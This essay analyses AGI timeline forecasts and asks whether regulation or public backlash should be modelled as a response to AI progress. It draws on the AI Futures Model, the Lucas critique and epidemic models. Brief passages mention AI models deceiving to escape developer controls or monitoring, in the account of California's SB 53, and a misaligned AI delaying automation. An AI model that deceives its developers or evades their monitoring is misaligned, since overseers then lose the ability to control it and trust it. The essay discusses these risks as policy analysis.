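# Regulation and public backlash as responses to AI progress in AGI forecasts

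## What AI timeline forecasts predict and where policy is missing from them

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, usually as a probability distribution over dates. A well-known example is the 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The essay *Biological Anchors* summarises Cotra's estimates as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People tend to quote only the median, which is the date at 50%, but the full distribution shows the uncertainty in the forecast, including about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

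Most public discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people do. Forecast dates depend heavily on the exact definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations.

AI timeline forecasts are based on quantities such as computing power, spending and the pace of research. They seldom include a policy brake, meaning a law, order, agreement or political pressure that slows the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI, as distinct from its use. Some forecasters say that their dates assume no brake, and others do not mention the possibility. How much this omission matters depends on how likely brakes are and how much they could delay the forecast dates.

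### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027*, finds the word AGI too vague to forecast. It uses narrower milestones, of which these three come up most:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the same idea for research as a whole. A company would prefer its automated researchers, with no humans, to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
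- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether such a system, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

TED-AI is the closest of the three to what most people mean by AGI, and the group uses the two terms interchangeably when it charts its past forecasts.

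### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The group's main tool is the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published on 31 December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company over time. Its inputs are the company's computing power ("compute"), its human research labour, and how much of the research AI takes over.

The central quantity is effective compute, *E*. This is the compute used for training, *C*, multiplied by software efficiency, *S*, so that better algorithms count as if they were extra chips. As *E* rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Human and AI coding labour together determine how fast the company can write experiments, and a separate stock of compute determines how many it can run. Neither fully replaces the other, so a company with unlimited programmers would still wait for chips.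 The model multiplies the resulting rate of experiment by "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, to get total research effort, *R*. Software then improves according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × *R*

where β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Higher *S* raises *E*, which raises the share of research that AI does, which raises *R*. If taste improves quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty, this loop speeds up without any extra compute. With Lifland's settings in December 2025 that happened in 38% of simulations. Many of the parameters are informed guesses, so the authors run the model repeatedly with values drawn from a range, and the spread of results is the forecast.

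None of these equations includes a government response. No term reduces *C* when *E* is high or when the public is alarmed about it. The only constraints inside the loop are technical, as ideas get harder to find and chips run short. Compute and human headcount enter as series that the authors project in advance. A user can test a cap on training compute by entering a lower series, and in August 2026 the group rebuilt part of the model partly to make such tests possible, but the user still has to choose the cap's date and strength.

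The same is true of a much simpler forecast that the group published alongside the August version. It has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Any effect of politics on the trend would have to show up in the five-month figure, which comes from past data.

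*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, has the same gap. It lets users change how far AI and human work complement each other, the returns to research, the limits of hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation. It also includes frictions that slow the build-up of computing capacity, but these represent the cost of expanding production quickly and do not depend on public opinion about AI.

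### Adjustments outside the model

Forecasters can still allow for politics by adjusting a model's output after it has run. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all made adjustments, but none gave regulation as a reason. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid 2032, mainly because the model was likely to have unknown errors, as the group's previous model had given dates that later looked too early. Lifland also thought that a shortage of suitable training data, which the model does not represent separately, might slow progress. Kokotajlo added a year, largely out of caution. In August 2026, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, citing rough input data and the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI would delay automation.

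The supplementary material was less clear and implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. In August 2026 the authors corrected this, explaining that they had given the question little thought and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns. They edited the supplement and said that from then on their dates would be conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

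For the model's first eight months, readers could not have known whether a published median had been adjusted for government action. This is a small episode, but the forecast is probably the most carefully documented of all timeline forecasts, so I would not expect others to be clearer.

### The dates as of November 2026

The group's forecasts have become much earlier since April 2026, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave medians for Automated Coder of mid 2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid 2030 (Lifland). In the current forecasts, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

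A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid 2028.

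Not everyone accepts the new dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that getting from there to TED-AI may require things that research alone cannot supply, such as data from other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of recent progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little.

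These disagreements are about technology, but the 2027 date for SAR also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges companies to slow down through an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they did, the dates would no longer apply. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict, illustrates how large the effect might be. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is five times the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in April. The group's separate proposals for pacing development in the United States date from August 2026.

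### An early exchange about the omission

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it might take to train a transformative model, using the human brain as a guide, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Cotra qualified the forecast by noting that the report did not attempt to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", meaning events that arise outside the model.

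In 2022 Cotra published an update that brought the median forward to 2040. A reader asked in the comments how regulation would affect the forecast. The reader argued that to transform the economy, AI would have to take over much of management, including decisions that people now make, and asked whether politicians, voters and ethics committees would allow this. Nuclear power and human cloning had met many restrictions, although cars, electricity and computers had met few at first. Cotra's approach also made slowing AI look feasible, because if compute is the main constraint, governments can restrict it through chip factories, which cost billions and are hard to hide. The reader granted that the advantage of being first might push countries to speed up instead, but thought this view too pessimistic about international cooperation.

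If regulation delayed progress by, say, 20 years, every forecast that assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight because it left out one of the largest factors. By comparison, two years of new evidence moved Cotra's median by about 12 years. The reader accepted that a forecast is not misleading if it states that assumption plainly.

Another commenter doubted that regulation would come in time. They argued that people play down each advance once it has happened, so serious demands for control would start only after AGI existed. They also expected the issue to become a partisan fight and governments to want the technology for themselves. The first reader replied that one can predict attempts at regulation without being hopeful about them.

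Commenters on another forecast, *Updating my AI timelines*, discussed what regulation would slow. One expected rules to delay the wide use of AI, especially the replacement of workers, without much changing the date at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Another replied that a tax on AI chips would plainly delay that date too. The first agreed, but thought rules of that kind would be much harder to bring about. A country could therefore regulate AI heavily without changing the forecasts in this section, because they concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

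Cotra's forecast has so far gone wrong because of a technical assumption, not because it left out policy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. That error made the forecast too slow, whereas leaving out regulation or backlash that slowed progress would have made it too fast.

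That record is one argument for leaving politics out of forecasts, and the poor quality of political forecasts is another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked Kokotajlo's predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical ones had held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. A forecast without policy sticks to the questions forecasters answer well. A government deciding whether to act also needs a forecast that leaves out its own response, and the UK government's AI scenarios exclude its own policy. But Nardo also argues that politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go. If so, technical predictions account for less and less of the outcome.

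A forecast of when AGI will actually arrive has to include policy. The easy way is to multiply probabilities. If there is a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 with no slowdown, and a hypothetical 20% chance that regulation or public backlash prevents it, the overall chance is 40%. This treats policy much as Cotra's caveat did, as an outside event that is no more likely when AI is advancing fast than when it is stuck. The reader who questioned Cotra thought people would object because AI was taking over decisions, and would have more reason to object as it took over more of them. If that reader is right, 20% is too low for fast progress and too high for slow progress, and a single multiplication gives the wrong answer. This leaves open whether forecasts should treat policy as a matter of chance or as a response to AI progress.

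## Outside shock or response to progress: the distinction

A policy brake is exogenous if the forecaster sets its probability outside the model, regardless of how far or how fast AI has advanced. It is endogenous if the model calculates its probability or strength from capability, incidents, job losses or other results of AI progress. The terms describe how a model treats an event, so an export ban on chips could be exogenous in a model of one AI company and endogenous in a larger model that includes governments.

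Epidemiologists use the same terms for the ways people react to a disease. *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to sort more than 40 models from 37 papers. In an exogenous model, people's caution stays fixed or changes on a schedule the modeller chose in advance, for example from the date of a lockdown. In an endogenous model, caution depends on the state of the disease, such as the number of current cases or deaths, so behaviour and the disease affect each other. By this standard, a user of the AI Futures Model who enters lower compute from 2028 onwards has added an exogenous slowdown, even if they had good political reasons for choosing 2028.

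A simple check is to run the model twice, changing only the speed of AI progress. If the chance of a brake in a given year is the same in both runs, the brake is exogenous. An endogenous brake can still involve luck. For example, a model might give a law a 10% chance of passing in any year when AI can replace programmers and 1% in any other year. That law would be endogenous, even though nobody could say when it would pass.

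### When people react to the forecast

People can also react to a forecast about AI rather than to AI itself. If a government reads that AGI is likely within three years and stops it, the forecast is self-defeating, because the government's belief in it makes it wrong. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives climate change as an example. Scientists predict severe harm, governments invest in green technology largely because of those predictions, and the worst predictions then probably do not come true. Epidemic forecasts can have the same effect. In 2020 the model of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) was a key influence on American COVID-19 policy, as Weitz, Park and colleagues noted in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (2020), so its forecasts of deaths could change how many people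 died.

An endogenous brake is a response to AI progress itself, so it would be just as likely if the forecaster had kept the forecast secret. Governments would still see the accidents or the job losses. A self-defeating prediction leads to a brake because people read it, so keeping it secret would make that brake less likely.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a forecaster can often find a number that stays accurate after it is published. Suppose the chance of AGI within three years would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by half a point. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 30%, but publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, so that forecast would be accurate. At least one such number exists whenever the true chance changes continuously with the published one. There may be none if people react abruptly,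 for instance if a government would ban the research as soon as the forecast passed 50%.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts, one for a world that does not respond to AI progress and others for worlds that do. It suggests that experts disagree about AI risk partly because they assume different responses without stating them. It adds that some may underestimate how much the world will respond, an error known as sleepwalk bias. Conditional forecasts solve the problem of publication, but they do not establish how likely each response is.

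### Hard cases

If a party that wants strict AI rules wins a national election, the win is an outside shock if voters chose the party because of high prices or a scandal, and a response to progress if they chose it because AI had taken their jobs. Most elections would be a mixture. A forecaster can model that in two steps, first drawing the winner at random and then making the winner's chance of passing a law depend on AI capability.

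A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would slow AI whatever its cause. An order reserving the remaining chips for the army would be a policy brake, but the destruction of a chip factory would not, because it involves no law or order to slow development. Both events would be exogenous if the countries were fighting over territory, but endogenous if one attacked because it feared the other's lead in AI, since a larger lead would have made the attack more likely. The loss of chips could be the same in either case, so a forecaster has to classify the war by its cause rather than its effect on AI.

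A law that passes shortly after the release of a powerful model is not necessarily a response to it, since legislation is slow and the bill probably existed before the release. The test is whether the same law would have passed at the same time if the company had not released the model. If the release revived a stalled bill, the law is endogenous. If the release only led legislators to add stricter terms to a bill that was about to pass anyway, the law's strictness is endogenous but its date is not.

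A law passed because of a forecast is the hardest case to classify, because forecasts change with AI progress. The AI Futures Project's November dates rest partly on METR's estimate of recent progress, so a legislator who acted on them would be reacting indirectly to AI progress. A model could treat the law as endogenous and the forecast as one way news of progress spreads. The forecast is self-defeating only through the effect that publishing it adds to what legislators would have learned anyway.

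### Three brakes in two worlds

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose capability *C* rises evenly from 0 (today) to 1 (AGI) over *T* years, where *T* is 3 in a fast world and 12 in a slow one. In either world, regulation or public backlash may act as a brake before AGI.

The hazard of a brake is the chance per unit of time, or per unit of capability gained, that it strikes now, given that it has not struck yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. In each short interval Δ*t* the brake fails to strike with probability 1 − hazard × Δ*t*. Multiplying these probabilities over all the intervals gives e^(−*H*), the chance that it never strikes, so

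probability of a brake before AGI = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A time-based brake has a hazard of 5% a year regardless of what AI can do. In the fast world *H* = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%. In the slow world *H* = 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and the probability is 45%. This brake is exogenous, yet it is about three times as likely to occur in the slow world because it has four times as long to occur.

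A capability-based brake has a hazard of 0.5 per unit of capability. Capability rises by one unit in both worlds, so *H* is 0.5 and the probability is 39% in both. The hazard per calendar year is about 17% in the fast world and 4% in the slow one.

A speed-based brake has a yearly hazard of 1.5 times the square of the speed, where the speed is 1/*T*. Over *T* years, the total hazard is *H* = 1.5 × (1/*T*)² × *T* = 1.5/*T*. *H* is 0.5 in the fast world, which gives a probability of 39%, and 0.125 in the slow world, which gives a probability of 12%.

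| Brake | Yearly hazard | *H*, fast world | Chance, fast world | *H*, slow world | Chance, slow world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 0.05 | 0.15 | 14% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Capability-based | 0.5/*T* | 0.5 | 39% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Speed-based | 1.5/*T*² | 0.5 | 39% | 0.125 | 12% |

The square is essential because a brake is likelier in the fast world only if the political reaction grows more than in proportion to the speed of progress. If the hazard rose only in proportion to speed, *H* would be a constant times 1/*T* times *T*, which is the same in both worlds, and the brake would behave exactly like the capability-based one. People in the fast world see AI change four times as quickly, but they have a quarter of the time to act.

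To see the effect on a forecast, suppose that the fast world has a probability of 60% and the slow world 40%, and that a brake, if one occurs, delays AGI by five years. AGI then arrives after 3 or 8 years in the fast world and after 12 or 17 in the slow one. These figures are invented and ignore the response lag, the time a political reaction takes to slow development.

| AGI arrives after | No brake | Time-based | Capability-based | Speed-based |
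|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| 8 years | 0% | 8% | 24% | 24% |
| 12 years | 40% | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| 17 years | 0% | 18% | 16% | 5% |
| Median | 3 years | 3 years | 8 years | 8 years |

The time-based brake leaves the median wait for AGI at 3 years, because most of its delays occur in the scenario where progress was already slow. The other two brakes both raise the median to 8 years, but the chance of waiting 17 years is 16% with the capability-based brake and only 5% with the speed-based brake.

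Adding political uncertainty to a forecast can also widen or narrow the spread of dates. Without a brake, the standard deviation is 4.4 years. The time-based brake raises it to 5.6 years because it pushes late dates later. The speed-based brake lowers it slightly, to 4.3 years, because it removes many of the earliest dates and few of the others.

### Why a separate delay goes wrong

The simplest way to include politics in a technical model is to add a randomly drawn "regulation delay" to each simulated date. The delay does not depend on how quickly AI advanced in that simulation, so the model leaves out any correlation between speed and delay.

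In the example, the speed-based brake takes effect in 28% of cases. A forecaster who knew this figure might give every simulation a 28% chance of a five-year delay. The average delay would be correct, at 1.4 years, but the chance of AGI after 3 years would be 43% instead of 36%, and the chance of a 17-year wait would be 11% instead of 5%. With the time-based brake, which takes effect in 26% of cases, the same shortcut makes the chance of AGI after 3 years too low, at 44% instead of 52%.

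If *D* is the delay added to *T*, the variance of the final date is Var(*T*) + Var(*D*) + 2 Cov(*T*, *D*). Drawing *D* independently of *T* sets the covariance to zero, but the true covariance is positive for the time-based brake and negative for the speed-based one.

The shortcut is right only for the capability-based brake, which is endogenous, so making a brake exogenous does not make it safe to add separately. Similarly, multiplying the chance of TED-AI before 2028 by the chance of no brake gives the correct answer only if the second probability is for worlds where AI advances fast enough to meet that date, rather than an average over fast and slow worlds.

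### The Lucas critique

Economists met a related problem in the 1970s. Their forecasting models had the general form

*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*))

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *θ* is a set of parameters estimated from past data and *ε* is chance. To compare policies, economists put different values of *x* into the model and kept *θ* fixed. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that *θ* describes how people behave, and people behave according to the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes *θ*, and the old estimates no longer apply. This is the Lucas critique.

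One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimate treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments used the credit to stimulate the economy for a limited time, and a company that expects it to end will hurry to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always brief credit would have about 7 times the effect in the standard estimate, and a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. He thought more realistic delays in investment would reduce these figures somewhat, but the true effect could still be several times the standard estimate.

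Lucas instead proposed writing policy *x* as a function of the state of the economy *y*, parameters *λ* that describe the policy rule, and a random term *η*: *x*(*t*) = *G*(*y*(*t*), *λ*, *η*(*t*)). If *y* includes AI capability, this is the general form of an endogenous brake. Because people adapt to the rule, the behavioural parameters also depend on it and become *θ*(*λ*).

The parallel is not exact, because Lucas was mainly concerned with how people react to policy, whereas an endogenous brake is policy reacting to AI. But both reactions could matter for AGI forecasts. If AI companies expected a law to take effect once AI reached a certain level, they might rush to finish their largest training runs first. A trend estimated before anyone expected the law, such as the five-month doubling time in Kokotajlo's simple forecast, would then be wrong even before the law took effect.

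Economists also distinguish counterfactuals, which describe what would happen under a given policy, from forecasts, which must predict the policy too. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, used the distinction to explain inconsistencies in Lucas's own approach, and argued that modelling policy as something policymakers choose can improve forecasts. In these terms, a date for AGI that assumes no slowdown is a counterfactual.

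### Epidemics in which people react

Epidemiology has better evidence on the question, because forecasters can check their models against many outbreaks. In the simplest models, each infected person passes on the disease at a constant rate, and the epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect.

Leaving out people's reactions can produce large errors. In *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to the first weeks of a 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, then ran it forward with the treatment beds that actually became available but no change in behaviour. Half the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, when the actual number was 623. The researchers warned that this run rested on little data, but they got a good fit to the whole outbreak only when they let people become more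 willing to seek treatment and accept safe burials. The response is still exogenous, because awareness in the model starts to rise on day 42, a date they took from reports of the public health campaign. That works well for explaining a past outbreak, but a forecaster at the start of one would not know the date.

An endogenous model doesn't require a preset date for the response. Weitz and colleagues' epidemic model divides the transmission rate by 1 + (*δ*/*δ*c)^*k*, where *δ* is the daily death rate, *δ*c is the death rate at which transmission halves, and *k* sets how sharply people react. The epidemic stops growing when each case infects only one other person. Early in the epidemic, this happens at about *δ* = *δ*c × (*R*0 − 1)^(1/*k*), where *R*0 is the number of people each case would infect if nobody reacted. With *R*0 = 3, *k* = 1 and transmission halving at 50 deaths a day, deaths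 level off near 100 a day. People become more careful if deaths rise further and relax if they fall, which produces a long plateau instead of a single peak. Regulation or backlash that tightened and loosened in this way would affect AI progress very differently from a fixed delay.

Real people did not quite follow this rule. In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, and the model could reproduce this only with fatigue added. A forecaster who correctly identifies what people react to can therefore still mispredict how they react.

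Models that include a reaction nonetheless tend to do better. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant-rate model with three in which transmission falls as deaths rise, using COVID-19 deaths in 20 American locations from March to July 2020. Each of the three fitted better in at least 18 locations. The constant-rate model overestimated the final share of people infected by a median of 2.96 percentage points. It also underestimated how infectious the virus was, with *R*0 lower by a median of 1.26, because it fitted a single rate to a period in which people had already become more careful. AI forecasters could make a similar mistake if political pressure had already slowed the leading companies and they took the slowed trend for the natural speed of the technology.

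*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 61 models. Models that only fitted curves to past data did well over a few weeks, but models that represented how the disease spreads did better beyond four or five weeks. One IHME model included a crude trigger function that switched policies on and off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million people per day. The paper's own very simple model, in which transmission falls as people perceive a greater risk of death, gave useful forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead and was about as accurate as the best of the others.

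### The case for keeping the brake exogenous

Most COVID-19 forecasters did not model how policy would respond to the epidemic. Among the models that forecast deaths, *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah, 2023) found only one that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic worsened. There are good reasons to be cautious about modeling such responses, and some are stronger for AI.

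An exogenous brake has few free parameters. The time-based brake above needs only one probability, whereas an endogenous brake needs a trigger variable, a function linking it to the hazard, and probably a response lag. With so many choices, a forecaster can get almost any result. The problem is not always severe. Jadbabaie and colleagues used a rule with only three parameters, in which people react to both the number of cases and how quickly it is changing. Its forecasts one, three and four weeks ahead were about as good as those from a combination of at least 30 leading models. The AI equivalent would be a brake that responds to both capability and the speed of progress.

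The shortage of data is harder to get around. Pant and colleagues had daily deaths from 20 places, but nobody has records of 20 approaches to AGI, some of which governments stopped. Modellers can sometimes manage with less data. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) presents a feedback model that needs no surveys or mobility data. But it still relies on regular reports of new infections, and there is no comparable series for brakes on frontier AI. Lucas also accepted that nobody can reliably predict the effects of policies that follow no known pattern, and that his critique only occasionally matters for short-term forecasts. That second point may apply to a forecast date as close as 2027, but Lucas also warned that some policies change behaviour at once.

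The best argument for treating regulation and backlash as outside shocks is that a conditional forecast is easier to understand. People who disagree about politics can still share a technical forecast. But readers may mistake the condition for a prediction. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* includes a "no change" forecast for Liberia that was too high for six weeks running, and even the alternative forecast, which assumed some improvement, was too high. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that the Imperial College London model also tended to overestimate, probably because individuals and governments react when conditions get worse.

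Forecasters can keep the conditional forecast and still avoid the error of treating the delay as separate if they ask for two probabilities of a brake, one if AI advances quickly and one if it advances slowly. In the example, probabilities of 39% and 12% exactly reproduce the results of the speed-based brake without a trigger function. This adds only one number to the usual method, and people who study politics can estimate it without knowing how the technical model works.

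## The argument that society reacts more strongly as AI improves

Several writers have given reasons to think that forecasters should assign a higher probability to a brake on AI if progress is fast than if it is slow. Their combined argument is that people act to avert disasters they can see coming, that AI's advance will be easy to see, that governments will tighten the rules as it continues, and that faster progress will provoke a stronger reaction.

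### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that people who predict the future often assume society will sleepwalk into disaster, because they underestimate how hard others will work to avoid it. Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that the world would run short of natural resources, or that computers would fail in 2000 because of the way they stored dates (the Y2K bug). Schubert thought that most of these disasters could have happened, and that people prevented them through determination and ingenuity.

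Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A warning stated as a prediction will usually be too pessimistic.

Commenters offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War but failed. Germany invaded the Soviet Union although many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that societies do sometimes sleepwalk, only less often than people expect. Both sides had picked their examples, and one commenter pointed out that testing the claim would take a representative sample of predicted disasters.

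Schubert then listed the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily observe it, or doubt that it will happen.
- Voters have more immediate concerns.
- The parties are in conflict, or each leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

Schubert said AGI might be a disaster that is hard to observe. AGI might also arrive too fast, since rapid progress could make an effective response less likely even if it alarmed people more.

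Society can also respond to a danger without slowing the technology. Programmers dealt with the Y2K bug by repairing software. Another commenter's list of averted disasters includes famine, which better farming prevented, and running out of oil, which new extraction methods postponed. The equivalent for AI would be better safety research. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a good reason to expect more effort on safety, but a weaker reason to expect policies that slow AI.

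### Barnett's case against "an inattentive humanity"

Barnett (2023) applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published that November. Barnett had noticed that in stories about AI risk, governments tend to ignore the danger until it is too late. In one by Marius Hobbhahn, a virus designed with AI kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more, but would react differently to harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

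Barnett gave three reasons to expect a serious response. AI would improve continuously and noticeably over years, so people would have time to see and study its failures. Policymakers think ahead and often take expert advice. People also naturally don't want to be killed by AI. Barnett therefore expected rules to become stricter and broader as companies released more powerful systems. If those rules slowed development, they would be a capability-based brake.

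The evidence was the burst of activity in 2023, which included President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British summit and hearings in Congress. All this happened while AI had barely affected the economy.

Some commenters disagreed with Barnett about the cause. They thought these measures had passed because campaigners worked hard for them, and that similar measures might not follow without similar work. Barnett had already argued in the post that the timing suggested the cause was mainly recent advances in language models. Another commenter noted that China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in early 2022, and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before many people worried about catastrophic risks. But the same commenter thought campaigners had influenced key parts of Biden's order.

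Others accepted that rules would come but doubted that they would work. Tobacco and asbestos companies, for example, had held off serious restrictions for decades. And if AI began to improve itself rapidly, it could advance too fast for any law to keep up, even if legislators had been attentive until then.

Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. In 1998 Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for copying that infringed no copyright, and some people think it has discouraged research on cryptography ever since. Barnett preferred rules designed to start modestly and tighten as evidence accumulates.

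### How far the law has moved

Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation or have a second model check its answers for lies.

In a footnote, Barnett raised the probability range for regulation to 75–94% if transformative AI arrives before 2035. Few forecasters have published a probability of regulation that depends on AI progress. The midpoints are 75% overall and about 85% with transformative AI. Assuming, for illustration, a 50% chance of transformative AI before 2035, the implied probability of regulation without it is about 65%. The rules would still count if they arrived after transformative AI, so the higher figure does not mean that they would come in time.

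The law has not tightened steadily. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government then actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Models improved greatly during this period, so regulation does not depend on capability alone, and the change of president affected it more than several years of technical progress did.

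Federal policy shifted again in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, but their statements and actions changed noticeably after the announcement. This fits Barnett's argument much better, because officials who had opposed regulation responded to a visible gain in AI capabilities.

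California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has come closest to the forecast so far. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model using deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that developers must also describe how they identify and respond to such incidents. These provisions deal with deception that has come to light, but they do not prescribe the tests for deception that Barnett predicted.

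Congress has moved quickly by its own standards but has not finished. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* considers fast for any subject. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who are from opposite parties, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two days later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

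*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

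None of this yet fulfils Barnett's forecast, but evaluations of dangerous models could easily include tests for deception, and the deadline is eight years away. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* shows prices from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events, which put the chance of the forecast coming true at 82%. Manifold also gave a 49% chance that the United States would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028, and a 24% chance that it would ban AI research by the end of 2037. Forecasters can therefore be confident about testing rules and still doubt that the government will stop development.

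### The fire-alarm argument

Gradual progress helps only if people recognise it as a sign of what is coming. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that they would not. He was answering people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was closer, but the argument applies to governments too.

It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so they all tried to appear calm while watching the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows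 that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

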